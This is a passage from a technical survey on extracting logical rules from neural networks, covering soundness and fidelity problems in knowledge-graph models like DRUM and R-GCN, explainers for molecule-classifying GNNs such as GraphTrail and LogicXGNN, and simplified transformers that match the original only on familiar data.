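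Both errors occur in real systems. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which, like its successor DRUM, is built to produce rules. Both models learn a weight for each type of link at each step along a path. DRUM scores a possible fact by multiplying the weights along each path between the two things and adding up the results, and it predicts the fact if the total is above a threshold. To extract rules, it multiplies the weights of each rule's links to get the rule's confidence, and keeps the rules whose confidence is above a second threshold.

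Wang and colleagues give a small DRUM model for which no extraction threshold produces a rule set that is both sound and complete. The weights for "x has been in contact with z" and "z has y" are both 1, and the prediction threshold is 1.5. Each sick contact adds 1 to a person's score for flu, so the model predicts flu only for people with at least two. The matching rule, "if x has been in contact with z and z has y, then x has y", has a confidence of 1 × 1 = 1. An extraction threshold of 0.5 keeps this rule, which predicts flu for people with only one sick contact, although the model does not. A threshold of 1.5 discards the rule, leaving nothing to explain the model's predictions for people with two or more.

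This happens because DRUM counts matches and Datalog does not. Writing the contact condition twice, once with z and once with w, doesn't help, because z and w can both stand for Bob. The rule would have to state that z and w are different people, which ordinary Datalog cannot express. Wang and colleagues prove that some DRUM models have no faithful (sound and complete) Datalog program. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik had already proved the same for Neural-LP in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022). They add that earlier authors often claimed without justification that their rules explained the model, and usually judged the rules only by reading them.

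Setting the extraction threshold at least as high as the prediction threshold guarantees soundness but sacrifices completeness. When Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds equal on 12 benchmark datasets, the extracted rules accounted for less than 7% of DRUM's predictions, and in some cases for none.

Wang and colleagues also offer an algorithm that extracts a faithful program for any DRUM model by adding conditions such as "z and w are different". The algorithm tries so many combinations that it may be impractical. A version that needs less computation uses sound rules to explain every prediction on one fixed graph. Their other solution is MMDRUM, a variant of the model that takes the largest path score instead of summing the scores. MMDRUM cannot count, and extracting a faithful program from it took less than three minutes on every benchmark.

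The effect of this change varied widely. On a dataset of family relations, MMDRUM's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 93.1%, against 89.4% for DRUM. On one small benchmark, it was 31.9%, against 85.4% for DRUM. MMDRUM also cannot express rules that need two separate links between the same pair, such as "if x was born in y and lives in y, then x is a citizen of y".

### How added facts cancel a prediction

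Neural-LP and DRUM imitate rules, but most link-prediction networks, including graph neural networks (GNNs), do not. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala et al., 2024) examines R-GCN, a popular GNN.

An R-GCN stores a list of numbers for each thing in the graph. At the start, each number is 1 or 0, depending on whether a certain fact about the thing is in the graph. Each layer then computes a new list:

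new(v) = σ( b + A · old(v) + Σ over link types c of B_c · (sum of old(u) over all u that v links to by c) ).

A holds the weights for the thing's own numbers, B_c holds the weights for neighbours reached by links of type c, b is a constant, and σ is a function such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the list is called a channel. In the last layer, each channel corresponds to one kind of fact, and the network predicts that fact about v if the channel's number is at or above a threshold. To predict links, Morris and colleagues also give each pair of things that already share a fact its own list of numbers, so that "Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*" becomes a fact about a pair.

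This formula sums over neighbours, and the weights can be negative. For example, an R-GCN might give any novelist a score of 2 for "is a writer", subtract 0.5 for each university where that person teaches, and predict the label when the score is at least 1. The candidate rule is "if x is a novelist, then x is a writer". A novelist who teaches at two universities scores exactly 1, so the model still predicts "writer". At three universities, the score drops to 0.5 and the model no longer makes that prediction. The rule still derives "writer", so it is unsound.

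Adding conditions to the rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose novelists who have also won a literary prize get a score of 10. Then 19 teaching posts bring the score down to 0.5. A Datalog rule without "not" cannot require that links are absent, so enough teaching posts will produce a counterexample whatever conditions the rule contains.

Morris and colleagues turn this into a general test. They call an output channel unbounded if new neighbours can push its value down without limit. For a network with two layers, the counterexample to a rule goes like this:

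1. Build the smallest graph that meets the rule's conditions, with a different thing for each variable.
2. Link the thing in the rule's conclusion to a new neighbour, and link that neighbour to d further new things.
3. Choose the types of link, and the facts about the d things, so that their combined effect through both layers is negative. The score then contains a term equal to d times a negative number.
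4. Increase d until the score falls below the threshold. The rule's conditions still hold, but the network no longer predicts the conclusion.

This works for every rule about that channel, so one negative combination rules them all out. There are usually too many combinations to try, so Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random for each network. A negative combination proves that the channel is unbounded, but the channel may still be unbounded if the sample contains none.

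### A soundness test for a single rule

Other channels never decrease in value when the graph gains facts. The simplest are safe channels, which depend only on zero or positive weights all the way back to the input. Morris and colleagues also identify some channels that never decrease even though negative weights feed into them. For example, if a hidden value never increases as the graph grows, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a value that never decreases.

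For channels that never fall, a few runs of the network can settle whether a rule is sound on every possible graph:

1. Replace the rule's variables with made-up names in every possible way, including ways that give two variables the same name. If the rule requires two variables to differ, skip the cases where they match.
2. For each way, make a graph that contains only the facts in the rule's conditions, and run the network on it.
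3. If the network predicts the conclusion every time, the rule is sound. If it fails once, that graph is a counterexample.

The test works because any graph where the rule applies must contain one of these small graphs, though the names may differ. The other facts in the larger graph can only raise the score, so a finite number of runs is enough, which is not true of ordinary networks.

If a network adds up the values of neighbours, a rule extracted from it can fail when two variables refer to the same individual. Suppose each sick contact adds 0.6 to a risk score and the threshold is 1. The rule is "if x has been in contact with y and z, and both are sick, then x is at risk". If y and z are different people, the score is 1.2 and the rule holds. If they are the same person, the score is only 0.6 and the rule fails. Adding the condition that y and z differ makes the rule sound. The earlier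 networks of Tena Cucala and colleagues take the largest value among the neighbours instead of the sum, so merging two neighbours changes nothing and one graph is enough to check each rule.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that each network in a broad class with only non-negative weights, including networks that add up values from neighbouring nodes, is equivalent to a Datalog program with conditions such as "y and z differ". Extracting the whole program can take too long to be practical.

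### High accuracy without a sound rule

Morris and colleagues tested R-GCN on data where they knew the rules. They chose simple rules and added the facts that follow from them to WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and Freebase, a large collection of general facts. One rule pattern was "if x and y have link R, they also have link S". In one version, WN-superhier, they included many more consequences of these rules to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. They trained each type of network ten times from different random starting points.

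R-GCN was right on 99.66% of the test cases in WN-superhier. But all its output channels were unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for it. The same was true on every other dataset in the study.

They then trained a second version, resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. All its channels met the condition for the soundness test. On WN-superhier, 98% of the planted rules were sound, and accuracy was 99.67%. The table shows the effect of the same change on other data. In the last two rows, some of the planted rules contain an exception, such as "if x and y have link R, and y has no link S, then x and y have link T". The last column counts only the planted rules without exceptions.

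| Data | Accuracy of R-GCN | Accuracy without negative weights | Planted rules sound without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| WN-sym (links that run both ways) | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| FB-superhier (Freebase) | 98.87% | 99.67% | 51.9% |
| WN-hier nmhier (with exceptions) | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |
| WN-cup nmhier (with exceptions) | 83.32% | 62.74% | 50% |

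Making the rules sound barely reduced accuracy when the planted rules had no exceptions, but reduced it by more than 20 percentage points when they did. A network without negative weights cannot learn that a link should cancel a prediction. On WN-cup nmhier, such a network found 85% of the true facts but also predicted many false ones, which suggests that it had learned the rules but not their exceptions.

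A compromise also reduced accuracy. Morris and colleagues set only the smallest weights to zero, until a chosen share of the output channels could no longer fall. On WN-hier nmhier, making about 9% of the channels safe to test lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 79.48%, and none of the planted rules was sound. With just over half of the channels safe to test, accuracy was 69.59% and 30% of the planted rules were sound. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came before most of the gain in sound rules.

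On standard benchmarks without planted rules, the version without negative weights was more accurate on all three datasets. The gap was largest on NELLv1, where it scored 91.94% against R-GCN's 60.4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data used to set the prediction thresholds contained few usable cases. R-GCN found only 22% of the true facts on NELLv1, so a badly chosen threshold may explain much of its low score.

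### Counterexamples that may never occur

Morris and colleagues call the absence of sound rules very surprising and question whether accuracy is a useful measure for these models. But a rule is unsound if it fails on even one possible graph, however unrealistic. If the novelist network subtracted 0.0005 for each teaching post instead of 0.5, the rule would hold until someone had 2,001 posts. The test for unbounded channels uses only the sign of the combined weights, so it gives the same result for both networks. Ordinary training leaves weights of both signs, so it is perhaps not so surprising that every channel failed the test.

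The accuracy results also show that R-GCN had learned something close to the planted rules. Most of the true facts in WN-superhier followed from those rules, and R-GCN found 99.63% of the true facts in the test set. The rules would therefore score well on fidelity on that test set. Someone who only wants to describe the network's behaviour on similar graphs could reasonably use them, with a warning that they may fail elsewhere.

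That defence gets weaker when the graph changes, as it does when people train a GNN on one graph and then apply it to another, or to the same graph after it has grown. In real graphs, some nodes have far more links than most, and negative contributions are most likely to accumulate there. A rule that held for ordinary patients could fail for one with a long medical history because of true facts unrelated to the rule. Such a case would barely change an average over the test set.

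A sensible compromise would be to prove soundness only for graphs that could occur. For instance, the novelist rule is sound on all graphs where nobody has more than two teaching posts. Morris and colleagues list relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. Someone who knows the data would have to set the limit, and the rule's description would have to include it, because the guarantee does not apply beyond it.

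*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes networks that learn small logical circuits from examples. One network learned to determine whether one point in a graph can be reached from another within six steps. A formula extracted from it provably matches the correct definition on every finite graph in a declared domain. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Only 74 of 100 attempts in the main experiment produced a correct circuit.

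### Averages and scoring functions

The 2024 experiments used a simplified R-GCN. It summed the neighbours' values, although the original model can also average them, and it could predict links only between entities that already shared a fact. Papers from 2025 address both limits.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that average over a node's neighbours. In these networks, removing the negative weights is not enough to stop a score from falling when neighbours are added. If a person's only contact is sick, the average is 1, and adding nine healthy contacts lowers it to 0.1. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) also contains a proof that non-negative weights keep scores from falling for sums and maximums, but not for averages.

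Averaging limits which rules can be sound for a network. Suppose the rule "anyone in contact with a sick person is at risk" is sound for a network that averages over neighbours. It must then hold for someone with one sick contact and a million healthy ones, whose average is almost the same as if all the contacts were healthy. Morris and Horrocks prove that the network must also obey the rule "anyone in contact with anybody is at risk". In general, they show that sound rules of this kind reduce to rules that check a thing's own properties and whether it has certain types of link, but not its neighbours' properties.

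On WN-sym, the averaging networks without negative weights were 100% accurate but had only 0.4 sound rules each on average. With sums instead of averages, all the planted rules were sound on the same data. The way a network combines information from neighbouring nodes can therefore determine whether it has sound rules, even when its accuracy is perfect.

For any single prediction, Morris and Horrocks can construct a sound rule that specifies both the number of neighbours and their properties. On a benchmark about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Using a simpler sound rule wherever one existed reduced the average to 11.

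Some of the sound rules were absurd. One rule from the university data was that everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, and the network had apparently learned to treat a lack of incoming links as a sign of a publication. Like the asthma rule in the pneumonia case, this rule accurately describes the network even though it is false about the world. It exposed a mistake that accuracy alone would not have revealed, since the networks were right on 91.5% of test cases.

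*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) covers a design used in many systems, where a GNN gives each entity a list of numbers and a separate scoring function uses two such lists to decide whether a link exists. These systems can predict links between any two entities. The soundness test still works if neither the GNN nor the scoring function can lower a score when facts are added. Scoring functions that multiply and add can meet this condition with non-negative weights, but those that measure distances cannot, because they subtract one list from the other.

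On data with planted rules, this restriction typically lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and around half or more of the planted rules were sound. On the Freebase benchmark, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 91% with one scoring function. With another scoring function, NAM, accuracy on planted WordNet rules fell from 92.1% to 67.87%.

A large number of sound rules is not a sign of quality, because every rule is sound for a network that predicts every possible fact. On the NELLv1 benchmark, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound for the restricted NAM model. The model found every true fact, but its accuracy was only 53.24% because it predicted nearly everything.

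A scoring function can also force false rules on a network. DistMult, a common choice, always gives a link from x to y the same score as the same link from y to x. If a network that uses it predicts that Ann is Ben's mother, it must also predict that Ben is Ann's mother. Better training data would not remove this rule, because it comes from the formula.

### How hard it is to check a rule

The soundness test needs special weights. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that without them, checking whether extracted rules hold for every input is co-NP-complete. The proof applies to simpler layered networks that take a fixed list of numbers and replace negative sums with zero, and does not cover GNNs.

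A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For rule checking, that proof is a counterexample, like the one that refuted the toy network's rule for "low". Because inputs can be any real numbers, Wurm's proof instead lists which units are above zero and which conditions hold. With those fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and a standard algorithm can quickly check whether some input satisfies them all.

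"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. Wurm shows this by turning a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no choice satisfies the formula. A fast method for checking rules on all networks would therefore give a fast way to solve this logic problem and every other problem in co-NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that it cannot exist. Many particular networks and rules may still be easy to check.

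Wurm also proves that a finite set of rules with linear conditions cannot determine the exact numerical output of such a network for every input, unless the output is always the same. Rules about which class the network chooses can avoid this limit, because the class can stay the same while the numbers change.

For GNNs with non-negative weights that take sums or maximums, checking one short rule needs only a few runs, but finding all the sound rules can require checking many possible rules. In the 2025 experiments with scoring functions, the planted WordNet data had 605 possible rules with one condition and 90,508 with two. On the Freebase benchmark, the researchers checked only rules with one condition because there were too many with two.

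## Molecule classifiers explained by impossible molecules

A graph neural network can also give a single label to a whole graph, and researchers in drug discovery use such networks to screen molecules. Each atom is a node and each bond is a link. As in R-GCN, the network gives each atom a list of numbers that depends on the atom's neighbours. It then usually averages these lists over the molecule, and a final layer turns the average into a label.

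Tests of rule extraction often use two collections of molecules. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 compounds, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. BBBP contains about 2,000, each labeled by whether it can cross from the blood into the brain. The extracted rules link pieces of a molecule to a label, for example "if it contains a nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens), it is mutagenic". Unlike the formally sound rules for knowledge graphs, these rules have no proof of soundness, so researchers judge them mainly by their fidelity.

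### From subgraphs to formulas

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which works like this:

1. Run an existing tool that scores each bond by its importance to the network's answer. Keep the high-scoring bonds, which usually leave a few separate pieces of the molecule, called subgraphs.
2. Use a second graph network to turn each subgraph into a list of ten numbers.
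3. Assign each subgraph to the nearest of a few learned points. All the subgraphs assigned to one point make up a concept.
4. Fit a logical formula that predicts the original network's answer from the concepts present in a molecule.
5. For each concept, show the reader the subgraph closest to its point.

On Mutagenicity, the method used two concepts, which turned out to be the nitro group and everything else. The formula classified a molecule as mutagenic if the molecule contained the nitro concept, and its predictions matched the network's on 81% of test molecules.

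Two years later, *GraphTrail*, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, started from the network's own calculation instead. An atom's final numbers depend only on its computation tree, which lists the atom, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, for as many steps as the network has layers. GraphTrail collects the different trees in the data and ranks them by Shapley value, the average change in the network's performance from adding the tree to a set of other trees. An evolutionary search then looks for a short formula over the top-ranked trees that matches the network's answers. Finally, GraphTrail replaces each tree in the formula with the subgraph that most often produces it.

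### What the reader sees

Both methods measure fidelity before their last step, when the formula still refers to clusters or trees. The reader sees subgraphs instead, which may not mean the same thing.

Suppose a GLGExplainer concept covers 100 molecules, 60 with a nitro group and 40 with an amine group, and the network classifies all of them as mutagenic. The formula "if the concept is present, then mutagenic" matches the network's prediction for all 100. But if the picture of the concept shows a nitro group, a reader who applies the rule by hand will find only 60 of them.

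GraphTrail has a similar problem because different subgraphs can produce the same tree. If hydrogen atoms are ignored, a two-layer network cannot distinguish a carbon in a three-carbon ring from one in a six-carbon ring or the middle carbon of a five-carbon chain, because each has two carbon neighbours that also have two carbon neighbours each. The reader sees only one of these subgraphs. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the subgraphs in a formula for others with the same trees would leave its fidelity unchanged.

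They also measured the effect for GLGExplainer by checking whether the displayed subgraphs occurred in each molecule. Fidelity fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48% to 0% on BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset. The clusters often mixed different types of subgraph, and a random sample of five subgraphs from one cluster contained four types. The comparison does not include the same test for GraphTrail.

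The starting figure of 62% is well below the 81% that Azzolin and colleagues reported. Armgaan and colleagues suspect that information about the answer leaked into the original experiment. The code for the bond-scoring tool left out training molecules without the nitro or amine groups that mark mutagens, which pushed the explanations towards those groups. When all the training molecules were included, the explanations became more varied and fidelity dropped. If they are right, the rule about nitro groups came partly from this filtering.

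### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, try to keep each symbol in a rule tied to real pieces of molecules from the start. Their method has six steps:

1. For each atom, take everything within L bonds, where L is the number of layers in the network. Ignore the types of atom and compute a structural hash, a short code that is the same for neighbourhoods of the same shape.
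2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the averaged list of numbers for each molecule. Note which positions in the list the tree tests, and the thresholds it uses.
3. Apply the same thresholds to each atom's own list, which gives a 1 or a 0 for each position.
4. Combine the code and the 1s and 0s into a predicate, such as ("cde85e", 1). A molecule has this predicate if at least one of its atoms does.
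5. Fit a second decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the predicates in each molecule. Each path through this tree is a rule.
6. Collect the real subgraphs behind each predicate. If two predicates share a shape, fit another tree that tells them apart by the atoms and bonds at each position. These conditions are the grounding rules.

In a toy example from the paper, ("cde85e", 0) means that the central node is of type A, and ("cde85e", 1) means that it is of type B. Real grounding rules are longer. One BBBP predicate has two alternatives. The first requires an oxygen at a certain position and at least one carbon–oxygen bond among four particular bonds. The second requires no oxygen at that position, at least two carbon–oxygen bonds among the four, and no carbon–nitrogen bond.

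Step 3 is an approximation because the thresholds come from averages over whole molecules. If the average is above a threshold, at least one atom must be too, but a single atom above it is little evidence that the average is.

Step 5 uses only training molecules that the network classifies correctly, so the rule learner gets no examples of the network's errors. This is an odd choice for a method meant to describe the network.

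### Measuring fidelity on the subgraphs

Geng and colleagues also propose a new score, data-grounded fidelity, which tests the rules in the form that the reader sees. Let N(G) be the network's answer for molecule G, and R(G) the answer from the rules after a search for the displayed subgraphs in G. Each class c has a weight w(c). Then:

data-grounded fidelity = (sum of w(N(G)) over test molecules where R(G) = N(G)) / (sum of w(N(G)) over all test molecules).

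The answer counts as wrong if neither class's rule applies or if both do. The weights keep a rare class from having too little influence on the score.

The table compares ordinary fidelity, measured on the concepts, with data-grounded fidelity. NCI1 is a set of molecules labeled for anticancer activity, and IMDB is a set of networks of film actors. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer: concepts → subgraphs | GraphTrail: concepts → subgraphs | LogicXGNN: data-grounded |
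|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 62.16% → 38.98% | 73.90% → 65.93% | 81.36% |
| BBBP | 52.50% → no rules | 97.17% → 50.00% | 85.32% |
| NCI1 | 58.09% → 9.61% | 68.70% → 60.04% | 73.81% |
| IMDB | 53.50% → 0.00% | 66.67% → 35.35% | 74.16% |
| BAMultiShapes | 57.50% → 31.09% | 84.67% → 79.82% | 82.67% |

GraphTrail's largest fall was on BBBP, where its formula had matched the network almost perfectly. Geng and colleagues measured validity, the share of displayed subgraphs that are real chemical fragments from the dataset, and found that it was 0% for GraphTrail on BBBP.

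Rules made of impossible subgraphs can still score 50% because GraphTrail produces a rule for one class and assigns every molecule that doesn't match it to the other. An impossible subgraph never matches, so every BBBP molecule ends up in class 0. The rules therefore agree with the network on every molecule it puts in class 0 and on none it puts in class 1. If the two classes have equal weight, the score is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

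Without the weights, the score would depend on the class sizes. Raj and Mileo's *ActiMine-GNN* uses a cleaned version of BBBP in which 389 of the 1,640 molecules cannot enter the brain. If the network's answers were split in the same way, always answering "cannot enter" would give a fidelity of 24% and always answering "can enter" would give 76%, though the reader would learn nothing about the network from either.

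GLGExplainer scored below 50% on Mutagenicity for a different reason. All its subgraphs there were valid, but a subgraph representing one class was contained in a larger subgraph representing the opposite class. Any molecule with the larger subgraph therefore met both rules, which counts as an error. Even a valid subgraph can poorly represent the concept in the formula.

### A bug behind the impossible molecules

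GraphTrail's impossible subgraphs came from a programming error, and a comment in the code reads "! Incorrect". Geng and colleagues traced the error to a function that combines two copies of a computation tree, one with the atom types and one with only node numbers. The function matches nodes by their position in a list, but the two lists can be in different orders, so atom types are assigned to the wrong nodes. For example, a hydrogen can end up in a ring, which is impossible because hydrogen forms only one bond.

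According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the bug but said that it did not affect fidelity because they compute fidelity on the trees. That is correct, but it also means that the fidelity score could not reveal the bug. The published figures did not reveal it either, because the developers had redrawn the subgraphs by hand. Armgaan and colleagues had reported that GraphTrail's formula for Mutagenicity included six of eight chemical groups that chemists associate with mutations, but the redrawn figures make it hard to tell how much of that match came from the method.

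The 50% score on BBBP therefore partly reflects the bug. A corrected version would show real subgraphs and might score much higher, though it would still show only one subgraph for each tree.

### How large is the advantage?

The paper is inconsistent about Mutagenicity. Its introduction states that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs is chemically valid, but its results give a validity of 61.90%. The introduction's claim does hold for BBBP. The introduction also gives GraphTrail's fidelity on the concepts as 66%, but the results list 66% as the data-grounded score and 73.90% as the fidelity on the concepts.

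Geng and colleagues introduced the new score together with LogicXGNN, the method that does best on it, and the comparison favours LogicXGNN in several ways. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail are credited only when a displayed subgraph occurs exactly in the molecule. LogicXGNN is also credited when a piece of the right shape satisfies a grounding rule, which covers many more cases. This looser matching is defensible because readers see the grounding rules too, but it accounts for some of the gap. The paper also reports LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths.

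The BBBP score also raises a question because it doesn't seem to match the coverage figures. The paper reports coverage for each class, meaning the share of its molecules that the rules still get right after any invalid subgraphs are discarded. LogicXGNN has no invalid subgraphs, so if the classes have equal weight, the average of its two coverage figures should be close to its data-grounded fidelity. This holds on Mutagenicity, where coverage is 80.06% and 82.58% and fidelity is 81.36%. On BBBP, coverage is 47.86% for class 0 and 98.16% for class 1, which average 73%, well below the reported fidelity of 85.32%.

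Weighting the two BBBP figures by the class sizes in Raj and Mileo's version gives about 86%, much closer to the reported 85.32%. It is unclear why the figures don't match, and the two measures may differ in some other way. But if the reported score does reflect class sizes, it should be compared with the 76% that a constant answer would get rather than with GraphTrail's 50%. The coverage figures also suggest that LogicXGNN's rules miss more than half of the molecules in class 0.

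Two separate groups have shown that fidelity on concepts can mislead. Armgaan and colleagues found the same drop for GLGExplainer before LogicXGNN existed. However, only one group has provided evidence for the size of LogicXGNN's lead.

### A dataset with a known rule

BAMultiShapes is a more independent test. Azzolin and colleagues built it from 1,000 random graphs, to which they attached up to three shapes: a house, a grid and a wheel. Graphs with exactly two of the shapes belong to class 1, and all others belong to class 0.

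But a network may not learn the rule behind the data. Azzolin and colleagues' network misclassified every training graph with all three shapes, so it had apparently learned "at least two" instead of "exactly two". GLGExplainer's formula also put these graphs in class 1, so it matched the network rather than the rule behind the data. The test set contained no such graphs, so fidelity on the test set could not have shown whether the formula matched the network on them.

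GraphTrail cannot make chemical errors on this dataset, and its disadvantage almost disappears. LogicXGNN's data-grounded fidelity was 82.67%, compared with 79.82% for GraphTrail, whose score had a standard deviation of 3.64 points between runs. The gap is too small to clearly favour either method.

Geng and colleagues also say that LogicXGNN recovers the true rule, partly with trees of depth 5 and completely at depth 10. The rules they print for depth 5 only weakly support this. They match two of the eight alternative conditions for class 1 to pairs of shapes. The condition for the wheel and the grid requires predicates 280 and 113, but another of the eight is identical except that predicate 113 must be absent. Predicate 113 therefore makes no difference when the rest of the condition is met, so the rules do not require both shapes. LogicXGNN's rules also gave the true label for only 82.67%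 of test graphs, whereas the true rule should be right on nearly all of them.

A perfect fidelity score can be even less informative. LogicXGNN reached 100% fidelity on BAMultiShapes with two other types of network. Those networks classified only 47.5% of graphs correctly, so they had probably learned to give every graph the same answer, which is easy to describe with rules.

### Later comparisons

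In August 2026, an outside group, Cavalcante and Rocha, compared LogicXGNN with their own method, AXSGC, in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*. They tested both on a simplified graph neural network that labels single nodes. On Cora, a citation graph of scientific papers, LogicXGNN's rules matched the neural network's predictions on 78.6% of test nodes, and AXSGC's matched on 90.7%. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, the figures were 69.7% and 99.9%.

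This result has little bearing on molecules. The LogicXGNN paper only sketches a version for single nodes, and Cavalcante and Rocha used ordinary fidelity. Their scores also have a weakness much like GLGExplainer's. For each node, AXSGC first finds a minimal set of words that is enough to fix the network's answer, and its rules refer to the words in that set. Applying a rule to a new paper therefore requires running the network first, and the choice of words already depends on the network's answer, so a reader with only the paper and the rules could not reproduce the 99.9%.

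Raj and Mileo report a fidelity of 0.88 on BBBP, which is not comparable with LogicXGNN's 85.32% because they use the word for a different measure. They measured how often the network keeps its answer when it sees only the atoms that a rule highlights, about 17% of the molecule. This shows whether those atoms are enough for the network, but not whether a person could predict its answer from the rule.

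Some researchers build rules into the classifier instead of extracting them after training. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) puts logic layers inside the network. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the LogicXGNN group, goes further and replaces the network with decision trees that count structural patterns. These trees correctly classified 81.4% of Mutagenicity molecules and 87.1% of BBBP molecules, compared with 83.0% and 88.2% for the best ordinary graph networks tested. Because the rules are the classifier, they cannot misdescribe it, but they can still contain accidents of the training data.

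## Simplified transformers that match the original only on familiar data

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and attention heads pass information between them. Each head turns every token's list into three shorter ones, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares its query with the key of each token up to that point, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

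score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + …

It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with the highest scores getting most of the weight, and mixes the values in those proportions. A small layered network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The last layer scores the possible next tokens.

An attention head's keys and queries can each contain dozens of numbers, so researchers often compress them before trying to interpret the head. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a compressed transformer still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

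### Brackets and code

In the first task, small transformers were trained on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "([]){}". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Some test strings had the same patterns of opening and closing as the training strings but different types of bracket. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. In the second task, models learned to complete Java code and were then tested on more deeply nested Java and on code in other languages.

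The team simplified the attention heads in several ways:

- **Dimension reduction.** They recorded a head's keys and queries on training data and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the numbers vary most. They kept the first few directions and dropped the rest.
- **Clustering.** They grouped the keys and queries with k-means, the algorithm that also turns hidden states into the states of a machine, and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
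- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the token with the highest score.

They then put the simplified heads back into the model and compared its predictions with the original's.

The simplified bracket model matched the original closely on familiar structures, but less closely on strings nested more deeply than those in the training data. The code model showed a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar code.

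With one-hot attention, by contrast, the simplified model handled unfamiliar bracket strings better than the original did. A plausible reason is that the original spreads its attention over several of the many open brackets in a long, deeply nested string, while the one-hot version attends only to the best match. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles such strings.

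Friedman and colleagues found no such gap on deeply nested Java or on a SCAN test that uses the word "jump" in new combinations. SCAN is a set of simple commands to translate into actions.

### Why the dropped directions matter

SVD ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. A direction along which the training data hardly vary therefore ranks near the bottom, even if the network depends on it for other inputs.

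Suppose each key and query has only two numbers. In the training data, the first number in the keys has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. The first then accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 99%, of the keys' variance, so dropping the second looks harmless. Now suppose the model uses the query (1, 1) to choose between two open brackets, A and B.

| Input | Key of A | Key of B | Scores in the network | Scores after dropping the second number |
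|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.1) | A 2.0, B 1.6 | A 2.0, B 1.5 |
| Deeply nested | (2, 0) | (1.5, 3) | A 2.0, B 4.5 | A 2.0, B 1.5 |

On the familiar input, the network and its simplified version both choose A. On the deeply nested input, the second number is large for the first time, and the network chooses B while the simplified version still chooses A. Clustering has the same weakness, because it assigns a new key to the nearest old centre, however far away that is.

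More test data of the familiar kind would not reveal the problem. A useful check is to run both models, without refitting the simplified one, on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, and to report their agreement on those inputs separately. This needs no true labels, because the simplified model is compared with the original network's outputs. But somebody has to choose the right kind of difference, since the same check on deeply nested Java would have found nothing.

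### House prices outside the usual range

Fidelity on unfamiliar data still does not show whether the surrogate or the network is closer to the truth. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network with one hidden layer to predict house prices in California, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate was a linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, fitted to the network's predictions. Since the outputs are numbers, Eshbaugh measured fidelity with

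λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's predictions).

A surrogate that matches the network perfectly scores 1, and one that always gives the network's average prediction scores 0. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors against the real prices.

| Incomes | λ | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
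| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network's predictions equally closely on middle and high incomes. But it predicted prices less accurately than the network on middle incomes and more accurately on high ones. Both models were less accurate on high incomes, and the network's accuracy fell more. Anyone who used the surrogate to judge the network's accuracy in expensive areas would have been too optimistic.

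Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the bottom tail to the network being far from linear there. That may be right, but λ also falls when the network's predictions vary less, even if the surrogate misses them by the same amount. The surrogate's error against real prices was slightly lower in this group than for middle incomes, so 0.289 may exaggerate how nonlinear the network is there.

High fidelity did not guarantee accuracy on ordinary data either. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached a λ of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variance in real costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%.

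### Evolved rules for unusual patients

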